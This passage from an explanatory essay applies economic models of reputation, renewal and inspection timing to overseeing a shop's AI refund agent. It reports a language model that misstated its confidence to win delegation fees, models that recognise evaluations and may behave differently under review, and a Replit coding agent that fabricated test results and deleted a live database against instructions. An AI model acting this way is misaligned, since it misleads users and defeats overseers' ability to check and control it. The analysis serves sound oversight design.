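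The formula doesn't work when there is no drift, because random movements alone can take the agent's quality below the requirement. The formula then divides by zero, which wrongly implies that the agent could run forever. With the same daily movements and no drift, half of all runs would have fallen below 70% by day 317. Azevedo acknowledges that the average time is infinite in this case and restricts the formula to systems in which drift dominates.

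In Azevedo's simulations, autonomy time was almost exactly inversely proportional to the drift rate, across a hundredfold range of rates. But the formula's predictions were about 20% too long, so the shop's average would be about 25 days rather than 30. Real systems could depart further from the formula. Azevedo also applied it to a reconstructed software-delivery process with a buffer of 0.064 and a drift rate of 0.012. The formula predicted an autonomy time of 5.3 time units, but Azevedo does not report how long the process actually stayed above the required quality.

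A review restores the full 30 days only if someone also repairs the agent. If the shop checks on day 15 and finds that quality has fallen from 0.76 to 0.73, half the buffer is gone. Without a repair, the agent has 15 days left on average, and the next review should come after a shorter wait than the last one.

If one $400 review can cover the explanations and the delivery charges, the shop can use one timetable for both. Reviewing every 15 days instead of every 20 raises the cost of guarding against the delivery-charge fault by less than $2 a day.

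## Whether the hope of renewal makes an agent behave well

The refund agent has so far worked the same way whether or not its permission was about to expire. People often work differently when their job is up for renewal. A clerk on probation, for example, may stay late to earn a permanent job, a motive economists call career concerns. If AI agents or the people responsible for them share this motive, an end date could improve the agent's work as well as limit the damage from bad work.

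### How a career motivates

The standard model comes from Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper first published in 1982. In each period, a worker's output is

output = ability + effort + noise.

Nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's ability at the start. Employers see the worker's output but not the effort, and they pay a wage in advance equal to the output they expect.

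Suppose there are only two periods. In the second, the worker has no future pay to work for and makes no effort, so the pay equals the employers' estimate of ability. To form that estimate, they take the first period's output, subtract the effort they expected, and average the result with what they believed at the start. If ability varies between workers with variance *V*, and the noise has variance *N*, Bayes' rule gives the first period's result a weight of *V*/(*V* + *N*). An extra dollar of output therefore raises later pay by that fraction of a dollar. If a dollar in the second period is worth δ now, the worker keeps adding effort until

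marginal cost of effort = δ · *V*/(*V* + *N*).

Employers can work out this condition too, so the effort doesn't fool them. The worker still has to make the effort, because output below the expected level would look like low ability.

Over a longer career, each new result moves the estimate less. After *n* periods, the weight on the next one is *V*/((*n* + 1)*V* + *N*). Take a human clerk who handles refunds. Suppose ability varies between clerks with a standard deviation of $1,000 a month, luck varies with one of $2,000, and the clerk discounts the future by 1% a month:

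| Months on record | Effect of an extra $1 of output on next month's pay | Effect on all later pay, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 cents | $2.67 |
| 12 | 6 cents | $1.62 |
| 60 | 1.5 cents | $0.79 |
| 240 | 0.4 cents | $0.31 |

A new clerk gains more than a dollar from producing an extra dollar of output, and so works too hard. After five years, the clerk gains less than a dollar from it and does too little. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the original paper, whose results keep the same general form.

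The prospect of renewal therefore motivates most when the principal knows least about the worker's ability. A first renewal can matter a great deal to a clerk, while a tenth mostly confirms what everyone already believes. The motive lasts longer if ability keeps changing. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), MIT lecture slides, notes that effort then settles at a positive level, which is higher when ability changes more relative to the noise. The changes in ability that make the shop keep reviewing an agent would also give a human worker a reason to keep trying.

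### Longer terms made legislators work harder

In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) used two natural experiments in Argentina and found that politicians with longer terms worked harder. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shorter terms strengthened the motive to earn renewal.

When military rule ended in Argentina in 1983, the country elected all 254 members of its lower house at once. Members normally serve four years, with half the seats up for election every two years, so a public lottery gave half of them two-year first terms to start the cycle. Over the first two years, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, members with four-year terms attended 57% of committee meetings, against 51% for the others. They also introduced almost twice as many bills that later passed, and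 scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an index of all the measures. A lottery in 2001 gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years, and those with longer terms scored 0.46 standard deviations higher.

An earlier version of the study, Dal Bó and Rossi's *Term Length and Political Performance* (2008), attributes the difference to an "investment logic". Bills took an average of 327 days from introduction to approval, and only a quarter of the members won re-election. A bill that took the average time would pass after the term had ended if it was introduced in the last 45% of a two-year term or the last 22% of a four-year term, so members with short terms had less reason to start one.

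Campaigning does not seem to explain why members with short terms worked less. The gap did not widen in the second year, when those members would have been campaigning, and six-year senators worked harder than four-year ones when neither group had an election coming. Longer terms also made less difference to the effort of members in safe seats, who could expect to stay in any case.

These results show that very short terms can backfire, but they are weaker evidence that the hope of renewal doesn't motivate people. Argentine voters choose between party lists, so a diligent member may get little credit at the polls. The measures also cover attendance and the number of bills, but not the bills' quality. Dal Bó and Rossi limit their conclusion to terms that are already fairly short, which for a legislature means two years rather than 30 days.

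Whether the finding applies to an AI agent depends on how long the work takes to produce a benefit. The agent issues a refund in seconds and gains nothing from it a year later. The team that runs the agent is more like the legislators, because it might spend a month collecting difficult claims to test the agent on and would benefit only if the agent were still in use the following year. The team's incentive to do that work depends on how long it expects the agent to stay, including likely renewals, just as the incentive of a member in a safe seat depends on how long the member expects to serve.

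### The model, the vendor and the team

Career concerns are effective only on someone who values future work, will still be around to get it, expects the track record to decide who gets it, and can change how well the agent performs.

The model behind a typical refund agent meets few of these conditions. It earns nothing and may start each claim with no memory of the last. If its supplier replaces it in the second month, the renewal goes to a model that didn't build the record. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority as the evidence supporting that authority changes. It states that agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives. Companies give employees discretion partly because employees have jobs and reputations to lose, and Shajari argues that this safeguard has no straightforward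 equivalent in software.

In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) expect reputation to govern AI agents much as it governs people. They argue that reputation matters wherever buyers cannot see quality or conduct directly, whether a person or an AI does the work. They also imagine future agents choosing their own jobs and investing in their own skills.

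The two sides are partly discussing different things. The shop can use a record to decide which agent to keep even if the agent has no ambitions, and Zhang and colleagues are surely right about that. But a record can improve the agent's conduct only if the agent wants what a good record brings. Their model assumes it does, since the agent maximises its discounted profits. Shajari assumes the opposite, and neither tests the assumption. However, Shajari's word "inherently" leaves room for agents built or instructed to seek future work.

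The vendor has the clearest stake in renewal. Suppose it charges the shop $30 a day and spends $10 of that on monitoring that prevents serious errors. Without the monitoring, the agent would make a serious error every 20 days on average, and the shop would end the contract at the first. With the job's 1% daily chance of ending, the vendor expects to make $20 ÷ 0.01 = $2,000 if it pays for the monitoring and $30 ÷ 0.06 = $500 if it doesn't, so the hope of keeping the contract is enough to make it pay. But if the monitoring cost more than $25 a day, the vendor would do better without it, even though the errors cost the shop an average of $500 a day, because the vendor is protecting only its fee, which may be far smaller than the loss it could prevent.

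Data on product recalls suggest that this gap can be large. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of firms' value, but that welfare is only 26% of what it would be if firms made the right effort. The model's remedy is to tax each recall and pay firms a steady subsidy. The shop could imitate this with a higher daily fee and a penalty for each serious error.

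A vendor's effort also depends on whether its customers hear about its failures or its successes. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in lasting quality, and customers learn about that quality from occasional events. If the events are breakdowns, a firm with a good reputation keeps investing because it has the most to lose, while one with a poor reputation stops. If the events are breakthroughs, a firm stops investing after a success and starts again once its reputation has slipped. The shop should therefore worry most about a refund vendor whose reputation is already bad, and about a discount vendor that has just won a big deal.

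Finally, the people who deploy the agent have ordinary careers. The hope of renewal may lead them to test the agent more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to play down its incidents. Holmström's model describes them best, provided that somebody else keeps the record.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that does have a reason to want more work. In the model, a user faces one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which always succeeds and gives her a net gain of 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 for a chance at a reward of 1. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60.

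Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent knows which, and it reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic agents report whatever will earn them the most fees over the two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how often their tasks are easy. The user doesn't know which type she has, and sees how well the agent does only when she delegates.

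Honest reporting by everyone cannot last in this game. Suppose the user believes that all agents report honestly. If an agent reports high confidence and fails, she attributes the failure to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task can then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it fails.

In this model, fear for its reputation can restrain the agent only if one failure would cost it the next job. Let *w* be the weight the agent puts on the first round's fee, and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. A bluff on a hard task gains *w* now and has an 85% chance of losing 1 − *w* later, so the agent gains by bluffing if *w* > 0.85(1 − *w*), or *w* above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs less often, but it cannot stop altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. If the agent's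 reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. Over nearly 4,000 trials with different levels of trust and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. In the most impatient setting, it bluffed in 72% of the cases where the theory predicts a bluff every time. The payoffs it stated before each choice suggest that it held back because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how safe its reputation was.

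Such reports are much less useful. If half of all tasks are easy and every agent reports the way this model did, a high report means a 59.6% chance of success instead of 85%. That is just below the 60% the user needs, so she is better off ignoring the report.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, across the levels of trust they tried, a user who took these reports at face value lost 68% of the gains from delegation. She would still lose 71% of that amount even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. If every agent were strategic, she would benefit from using one only if more than 64% of them were able.

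The same pattern appeared when the model judged its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Asked plainly, it got 73% right and stated an average confidence of 82%. Inside the game, it got 67% right and stated 86%. Its confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well, with the difference between its average confidence when right and when wrong falling from 29 percentage points to 14.

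These results depend on the motive the researchers supplied. The prompt told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that it would receive 0.10 whenever the user delegated, and that it should choose the report that maximised its total payoff. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pursue future work at the user's expense when instructed to, but not that a refund agent under ordinary instructions would try to get its permission renewed. The model may partly have been acting out the word "strategic", since it bluffed on about 47% of hard tasks even in cases where, in theory, no report would win the user over.

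The design has other limits. It tested one model, used a formula in place of the user, and never ran the second round. The 68% assumes that strategic agents would have claimed high confidence on every task in that round. It also assumes that agents of low ability bluff as often as able ones, although in a smaller test the low-ability agents bluffed 11 percentage points less. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt, and other versions produced bluffs on up to 86% of hard tasks and losses of up to 85%.

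That sensitivity matters in practice because a vendor can write a prompt that the shop never sees. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay claims without review whenever its stated confidence is high. A vendor that charges per refund would then profit from an agent that always states high confidence. The shop should keep comparing stated confidence with actual results, even after the agent has built a good record.

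### Good behaviour while the stakes are small

An agent that cares about the future may behave well now only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. That person builds credibility through reliable service, and may at some point benefit from exploiting it.

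Suppose a dishonest vendor plans to steal as much as it can through the refund agent, once, and then disappear. It could take $4,000 under the shop's refund cap, or $10,000 if the shop lifts the cap after 53 clean days, as in the earlier plan. Allowing for the 1% daily chance that the job ends first, $10,000 in 53 days is worth about $5,870 today, so the thief waits. Its record is then as clean as an honest vendor's. The shop is now slightly more likely to be dealing with a thief than it was at the start, because 53 clean days screen out incompetent agents but not patient thieves.

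A gradual increase works better than a jump. If the cap rises by less than 1% a day, the thief gains nothing by waiting and might as well steal at the start, when the loss is smallest. Raising the cap from $4,000 to $10,000 then takes at least 92 days. If the thief also makes $20 a day in profit while it waits, the increase has to take about 140 days.

In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson finds a similar pattern when both partners are unsure of each other. In the best arrangements, the stakes generally start small and grow, the untrustworthy reveal themselves quickly, and trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. The untrustworthy reveal themselves more slowly if the partners can renegotiate as they go. A shop that tells its vendor the cap will rise slowly, then lifts it after one good month, may restore the thief's reason to wait.

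There is some evidence that people grasp this. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) reports an experiment in which pairs played two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Players cooperated more when the stakes were larger in the second round than in the first, but not too much larger. Players who could set the stakes themselves arrived at this arrangement, and gained more from it than players who were assigned the same stakes.

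None of this affects the evidence about an agent that is merely incompetent. It doesn't time its errors, so a clean record under the cap still counts in its favour. The shop needs a separate defence against a patient thief, because it doesn't know how long one would wait. The simplest is a ceiling on the authority the agent can ever hold, whatever its record. If the cap is permanently $4,000, a thief can't raise it by waiting.

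### A fresh start under a new name

The threat of losing a permission also fails if the offender can return under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a reputation as capital that attracts business. At any time, its owner can keep working honestly or cheat once, take a share of the money it handles, and start again from a weaker position. A better reputation increases both the future income that cheating would put at risk and the amount that can be stolen.

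Suppose the vendor with the $10 monitoring stops paying for it, loses the contract after 20 days on average, and returns at once under a new name. By then it has saved an average of $200. If the new name costs less than that, cheating repeatedly is more profitable than honest work, even though honest work was worth four times as much as cheating when the vendor couldn't return under a new name.

The cost of taking a new name includes the income lost while rebuilding trust. If the shop makes every new vendor work its first ten days unpaid, taking a new name costs a vendor about $300 in lost fees, and the monitoring pays for itself again. The disadvantage is that honest newcomers also have to work those ten days unpaid.

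The problem is worst where agents trade under names that anyone can create. Gatta and colleagues give the example of ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain with public registries of agents' identities and reputations. Anyone can read an agent's history, but the person behind the agent may be untraceable. A registered company that sells a refund agent under a signed contract can't disappear as easily.

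Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake, a deposit that the agent's owner forfeits after misconduct. For the shop, a $300 deposit would deter the vendor even if new names were free. They warn that stakes also make honest operation more expensive and may reduce the effort an honest agent puts in. If a well-monitored agent still made a serious error every 500 days, its vendor would lose an average of 60 cents a day in forfeited deposits, as well as the use of the money while it was held.

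A new name can hide incompetence as well as dishonesty, for instance if a vendor relaunches the same model as a new product. The shop should therefore ask which model an agent runs on, because past incidents involving that model are evidence about competence even if the company is new. It should also ask which company is responsible for the agent, since a company's broken promises are evidence about its conduct whatever model it now uses.

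### When protecting a reputation does harm

Badly wanting to keep its permission can make even an honest agent worse at its job. Holmström concludes that career motives can help or harm a firm, depending on how closely the work that builds a worker's reputation matches the work that earns the firm money.

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, study an extreme case of the mismatch. In Wolitzky's version, each motorist decides whether to hire a mechanic. The car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done but not whether the cars needed them.

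Customers won't hire a mechanic who has replaced a certain number of engines in a row. A good mechanic who is one replacement short of that limit will therefore do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine, to prove that he isn't the bad kind. The next customer foresees this and doesn't hire him, which lowers the limit by one engine. The same reasoning applies to each lower limit, until even the first customer won't hire him.

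Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the customer and the wrong one costs $200. Suppose also that a mechanic who has proved himself good can always find work. If the future makes up more than three-quarters of what a good mechanic cares about, he never gets the chance to prove himself, even if bad mechanics are very rare. His concern for his reputation keeps him from being hired, since customers would happily hire a good mechanic who thought only about today.

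The refund agent could fail in the same way if the shop judged it by how much it paid out. After a run of large refunds, the team running it might tell it to refuse the next large claim, genuine or not, to make it look careful. The shop has two advantages over the motorists. It deals with the agent for a long time, and Ely and Välimäki show that such losses are avoidable when all the parties have long-run aims. It can also investigate afterwards whether a claim was genuine.

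Judging the agent by customers' opinions would create the opposite bias. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission tests in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. An inspector who wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be lenient, and an agent whose renewal depended on customer ratings would have a similar reason to pay doubtful claims. The shop can avoid both biases by having staff check a random sample of claims, including refused ones, and basing renewal on how many the agent decided correctly.

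## Announced reviews and surprise reviews

If the shop reviews its refund agent every 20 days, the vendor soon knows when the next review is due. This does no harm if the agent works the same way every day. But a vendor that wants to keep the contract could maintain the agent well just before each review and neglect it the rest of the time. Economists call this window dressing. Surprise reviews make it harder, but some come too soon after the last one to be useful, and others come late.

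Whether a review should be a surprise depends on its purpose. The shop can use a review to learn what state the agent is in, and the prospect of a review can motivate whoever looks after the agent.

### When the shop only wants information

The delivery-charge fault starts once every 500 days on average and costs $1,000 a day until a $400 review finds it. With a review every 20 days, reviews and faults together cost $40 a day. If the shop instead holds reviews at random, with the same chance every day and an average gap of 20 days, the total rises to $60 a day. A fault then lasts 20 days on average instead of ten, because the expected wait for the next review is always 20 days, however long ago the last one was. The cheapest random schedule averages one review every 14 days and costs $57 a day in total.

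Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, prove a general version of this result. If inspections don't need to motivate anyone's effort, a principal who values information should inspect on fixed dates. Right after an inspection, the principal knows the quality of the work, so another inspection would add nothing. Uncertainty then grows until a new inspection is worthwhile, and a random date would usually miss that moment. They give the example of aircraft, which American rules require to be checked every 400 to 600 flight hours.

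### Why a vendor slacks after a fixed review

Their model also has a firm whose hidden effort affects quality. Quality is either good or bad, and it can change only when a shock arrives. The more effort the firm is making at that moment, the more likely quality is to be good afterwards. The principal can see the quality only by paying for an inspection. The firm's income is proportional to its reputation, meaning the belief that its quality is good.

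For the refund agent, a shock might be a software update or a new kind of fraud. Suppose one arrives every 20 days on average. If the vendor is spending $9 a day on upkeep, the agent is in good order afterwards 90% of the time. Otherwise it is faulty. The more the shop trusts the agent, the more claims it sends, so the vendor earns $30 a day when the shop is certain that the agent is in good order and $15 a day when the shop's belief is 0.5. As before, the job has a 1% chance of ending each day.

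Passing a review rather than failing it raises the vendor's income by $30 a day at first. The advantage fades as shocks make the result out of date, so it is worth $30 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01) = $500 in all. A day's upkeep has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% chance of leaving the agent in good order when it would otherwise have been faulty. On the eve of a review, that is worth $22.50 to the vendor. If the review is *s* days away, another shock may undo the benefit first, or the job may end, so a day's upkeep is worth only

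$22.50 × e^(−0.06*s*).

This exceeds the $9 cost only in the last 15 days before a review. The value of a day's upkeep to the vendor depends on the schedule as follows, starting from a review on day 0:

| Day | Next review on day 30 | Reviews on days 15 and 30 | Surprise reviews, 4% chance a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 | $9 | $9 |
| 5 | $5 | $12 | $9 |
| 10 | $7 | $17 | $9 |
| 20 | $12 | $12 | $9 |
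| 29 | $21 | $21 | $9 |

With monthly reviews, the vendor neglects the agent for the first half of every month. As a result, the agent is in good order only 46% of the time, compared with 90% under constant upkeep. The reviews overstate its condition because each one follows two weeks of care, and the agent is in good order at 62% of them.

Reviews every 15 days keep the vendor working throughout, but for most of the interval they give it more incentive than it needs. By day 10, upkeep is worth nearly twice its cost. Surprise reviews avoid this by keeping the incentive constant. Let *q* be the cost of upkeep divided by its value on the eve of a review, here 9 ÷ 22.5 = 0.4. With a shock rate λ and a discount rate *r*, the longest fixed interval that keeps the vendor working is ln(1/*q*) ÷ (*r* + λ), or 15.3 days. The lowest constant daily chance of review that keeps it working is (*r* + λ)*q*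 ÷ (1 − *q*), or 4%, which averages one review every 25 days. The fixed reviews cost $26 a day and the surprise reviews $16. Varas and colleagues prove that when information has no value of its own, reviewing at a constant random rate is the cheapest way to secure full effort.

The shop probably wants the vendor to keep maintaining the agent and also wants early warning of the delivery-charge fault. In that case, fixed reviews every 15 days cost $41 a day, including the damage from faults, while surprise reviews cost $66 a day because faults last longer. On these figures, fixed dates are cheaper if the fault does more than about $290 of damage a day. More generally, Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are favoured by cheap inspections, and surprise reviews by costly effort and quality that changes quickly.

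When both purposes matter, the best policy in the model can be a mixture. After each inspection, the principal waits for a period, then either inspects or switches to surprise inspections at a constant rate. The shop could wait until the tenth day, review the agent then with a 55% chance, and otherwise review it with a 4% chance each day after that. This would keep the vendor working throughout. The mixture suits uncertainty that grows quickly at first and then levels off. It has no advantage for the delivery-charge fault, whose cost keeps growing.

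Nursing homes in the United States behave much like the vendor. Their inspections are usually unannounced but tend to follow a predictable schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used records of staffing, care and health to show that homes make less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that truly unpredictable timing would increase effort as much as holding about 10% more inspections, with little loss of information. That is a smaller gain than the vendor example suggests, perhaps partly because the homes already don't know the exact date.

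### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The vendor can get away with neglect because the review shows only the agent's present condition. If neglect leaves a lasting trace, the choice between announced and surprise reviews can change. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which the choice between predictable and random inspections depends on whether effort mainly produces breakthroughs or prevents breakdowns. In the simplest version, a job ends at the first breakthrough or breakdown. An inspection reveals any neglect since the previous inspection, and the principal ends the contract if there was any.

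The refund vendor is responsible for preventing breakdowns. Suppose its fee is now a flat $30 a day, however much the shop trusts it, and that without monitoring, a serious error would end the contract after 20 days on average. To keep the contract, the vendor would be willing to spend up to $25 a day on monitoring, but monitoring costs $26. An honest vendor that pays for monitoring expects to make $4 ÷ 0.01 = $400, while one that skips it expects to make $30 ÷ 0.06 = $500, so the shop also needs reviews.

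Surprise reviews every 67 days on average are enough, because they reduce the profit from neglect to $30 ÷ (0.06 + 0.015) = $400. Announced reviews would have to come every 27 days. Surprise reviews deter neglect from the first day because one could come at any time. A distant announced review does little to deter a negligent vendor, because the vendor will probably have lost the contract to a serious error by then.

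Suppose the vendor of the agent that searches for a cheaper supplier of boxes charges $30 a day until it finds one. A proper search costs the vendor $10 a day and succeeds after 20 days on average. A vendor that only pretends to search never succeeds, and can go on charging. Announced reviews about every 12 days deter this, and so do surprise reviews every 12.5 days on average. But the shop would hold an average of 0.97 announced reviews before the job ended, or 1.33 surprise reviews. An honest vendor has often finished by day 12, so the first announced review never takes place, whereas some surprise reviews come in the first few days. A vendor that is only pretending will almost certainly still be there on day 12.

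Whether to announce reviews depends on whether careful work makes the job last longer or end sooner. Careful work prolongs the refund agent's job, which favours surprise reviews, but shortens the box search, which favours announced ones. The agent that negotiates discounts produces successes, as the box search does, but by this test it belongs with the refund agent, because each deal extends its permission and an agent that lands none soon loses it.

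If careful work doesn't affect how long the job lasts, and reviews detect all past neglect, announced and surprise reviews are equally good. The advantage of surprise in Varas and colleagues' model therefore depends partly on the firm's ability to repair its product before a review. If reviews sometimes miss neglect, there is more reason to space them out, because a second review soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. Announced reviews can then be best even for some work that prevents breakdowns.

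An announced review can also come too early. Cetemen and colleagues study a project of fixed length with at most one review, where the principal can pay only a limited bonus. The review lets the principal reward good early work with easier terms for the rest of the project. A review in the first few days is worse than none because it reveals almost nothing about effort. A late review reveals more, but leaves little of the project to which easier terms could apply. Some randomness in the date can ease this trade-off.

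### If the shop can't commit to surprise

Surprise reviews motivate a vendor only if it believes the shop will hold them. When they work, they find nothing wrong, so the manager who pays $400 for each one will be tempted to skip the next. A vendor notices when an announced review doesn't happen, but it can't tell whether the manager skipped a surprise review or none happened to be due.

Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, find that a principal who cannot commit to an inspection plan gains nothing from random inspections. In their model, the agent knows whether it is complying with the rules and reports this to the principal, who can inspect and impose fines. The best arrangement is to inspect on fixed dates. If the principal misses one, the agent concludes that the principal has stopped monitoring and stops making an effort, so the principal has a reason to inspect even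 when it already knows the result. When the agent reports a breach, inspections stop and the agent pays fines until it complies again.

Suppose the refund vendor earns a flat fee of $30 a day, losing the contract would cost it $3,000 in future fees, and upkeep costs $9 a day and works as before. Under this arrangement, the shop reviews the agent every 36 days as long as the vendor reports no fault. A vendor that reports one pays $14 a day until the agent is back in order, plus a one-off charge. The charge is zero for a report made just after a review, about $420 halfway to the next review and about $1,560 just before it. Because the charge keeps rising, the vendor gains nothing by hiding a fault for a few days, hoping it will be gone before the review. If a review finds a hidden fault, the vendor loses the contract.

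A shop that could commit to surprise reviews would need far fewer of them, one every 150 days on average. It would charge the vendor $12 a day for a reported fault, with no one-off charge. A vendor that hid a fault would save $12 a day but face a 1 in 150 chance each day of losing a contract still worth $1,800 to it, an expected loss of $12 a day.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make such a commitment believable. The first is to have someone who doesn't bear the cost of inspections schedule them. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The second is for a principal with many agents to inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results, so everyone can see that inspections are continuing. A shop with one refund agent could use the first method: its finance department would draw the dates,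 and customer service would carry out the reviews and pay for them. A company with 50 agents could use the second.

### Self-reports in place of reviews

Self-reports save money in this arrangement because the shop doesn't pay to discover faults that the vendor has already admitted. They also weaken the case for fixed dates. If the vendor reports every fault honestly, the shop learns nothing new from reviews, which serve only to keep the vendor honest. Achim and Knoepfle conclude that surprise reviews are then better for a principal who can commit to them. But this reasoning applies only to faults the vendor knows about. If neither the vendor nor the shop has noticed the delivery-charge fault, only a review will find it.

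Self-reports also need to be backed by the threat of a review. From the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the regulator.

A second model, in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025), removes the fines as well as the commitment. The principal can only approve or refuse the agent's work, and inspects only when the information is worth the cost of the inspection. Oversight then moves in cycles. After the agent passes an inspection, the principal trusts it and doesn't inspect for a while, and the agent makes no effort. Trust declines during this time, and once it is low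 enough the principal starts to inspect at random, which leads the agent to make some effort again.

After a failed inspection, the principal withdraws approval. Then either the agent works hard to recover and the principal inspects on a predictable date, or the relationship ends for good. It can end because the agent won't repair its work if it expects no inspection, and the principal won't inspect if it expects no repair. The refund shop could avoid this deadlock by giving the vendor a date for a new review when it suspends the agent.

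The agent can also end the deadlock by reporting that it has recovered, which prompts the principal to inspect at once. Some of these reports must be false, or the principal would have no reason to check them. Reports don't help while trust is high, because the agent would say whatever would delay the next inspection.

In the same model, cheaper inspections can backfire. The principal inspects more often, which shortens the period in which the agent enjoys approval without effort. The relationship is then worth less to the agent, so the agent may stop making any effort to preserve it. A shop that can commit to a schedule avoids this problem because it doesn't have to review more often when reviews become cheaper.

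### Who needs to be surprised

Surprise reviews are useful for motivation when someone would behave differently if they expected a review. The model behind a typical refund agent probably has no career to protect, so fixed reviews would be better if the shop ran the agent without a vendor and its staff maintained it equally well every day. But a vendor might switch to a stronger model for the week of the review, or have its own staff check every refund until the reviewers had gone. The team that runs the agent could do the same. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a review, surprise matters for what the review reveals about the agent as well as for motivation.

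The shop can keep much of the benefit of both kinds of review by announcing the date but not which refunds it will examine. On that date, it would draw a random sample from all refunds since the last review. For the vendor that neglects its agent for half of each month, the sample would show the agent in good order 46% of the time, which is the true figure, rather than 62%. The vendor could no longer hide two weeks of neglect by taking care in the two weeks before the review. This works only if the shop holds a complete log that the vendor can't edit, and reviewers can tell from the log whether each refund was right.

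## Cutting, restoring and reissuing a permission between reviews

The shop should reconsider a permission before the next review is due if there is an incident or if the agent or its job changes. In the simplest version of the refund example, an incident showed that the agent was incompetent, because only incompetent agents made serious errors. If good agents also make them occasionally, the shop has to decide how far to cut the permission after an incident and when to restore it. If the supplier replaces the agent's model, the shop has to decide how much to rely on the old record.

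### When one incident leads to another

An agent works from its own earlier output, so one mistake can cause the next. Most of the calculations so far leave this out because they treat errors as independent. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already invented data and test results, which might have served as a warning. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use this case to motivate a model in which each incident temporarily raises the risk of more.

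The model is called a Hawkes process, and its error rate is "self-exciting". In a simple version, the rate at any moment is

μ + the sum, over all past incidents, of α · e^(−*t*/τ),

where μ is the background rate, *t* is the time since each incident, α is the jump in the rate that an incident causes, and τ sets how long the jump lasts. Yan and colleagues also separate false statements from invalid actions, and let each kind raise the rate of both.

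Knowing about past incidents improved predictions of later ones in two datasets. The first consisted of logs from coding agents working on five software projects, with 78 sessions containing 52 incidents held back for testing. Adding the incident history improved predictions of when these incidents occurred by the equivalent of a 21% higher likelihood per incident. The second dataset had 9,017 scored decisions by agents doing benchmark tasks, including 270 failures, and the gain was about 15% per failure. The 90% interval for the gain excluded zero in both datasets.

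The evidence is weaker than it looks from these counts. Only eight of the 78 sessions had more than one incident, and those eight contained 31 of the 52 incidents. An earlier test on 26 sessions found a smaller gain, with a 95% interval that included zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that an unusually hard task could also produce several errors without one causing another.

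They also looked only for effects that fade within a few minutes or a few decisions. Their results are therefore a reason to interrupt an agent mid-task after it makes an error, but they do not show whether a bad refund on Monday makes another more likely on Thursday.

### A bad patch or a bad agent

Suppose the refund agent's errors do cluster over days, perhaps because it keeps notes on past cases and a bad note affects later decisions. A good agent's background rate is one serious error every 500 days, or 0.002 a day. After a serious error, the rate jumps by 0.05 a day, and the increase fades with τ = 5 days. At $10,000 an error, the agent's $100 daily saving covers a rate of up to 0.01 a day. The shop should therefore pause the agent until

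0.002 + 0.05 · e^(−*t*/5) = 0.01, or *t* = 9.2 days.

If the agent kept working through those nine days, it would save about $900 but cause further errors costing about $2,700 on average, including the errors that those errors lead to.

A pause helps only if the risk falls while the agent is idle. A bad note in the agent's memory remains a risk until somebody finds and deletes it, however long the pause lasts. Fraudsters who have found a trick that works will probably try it again when the agent returns.

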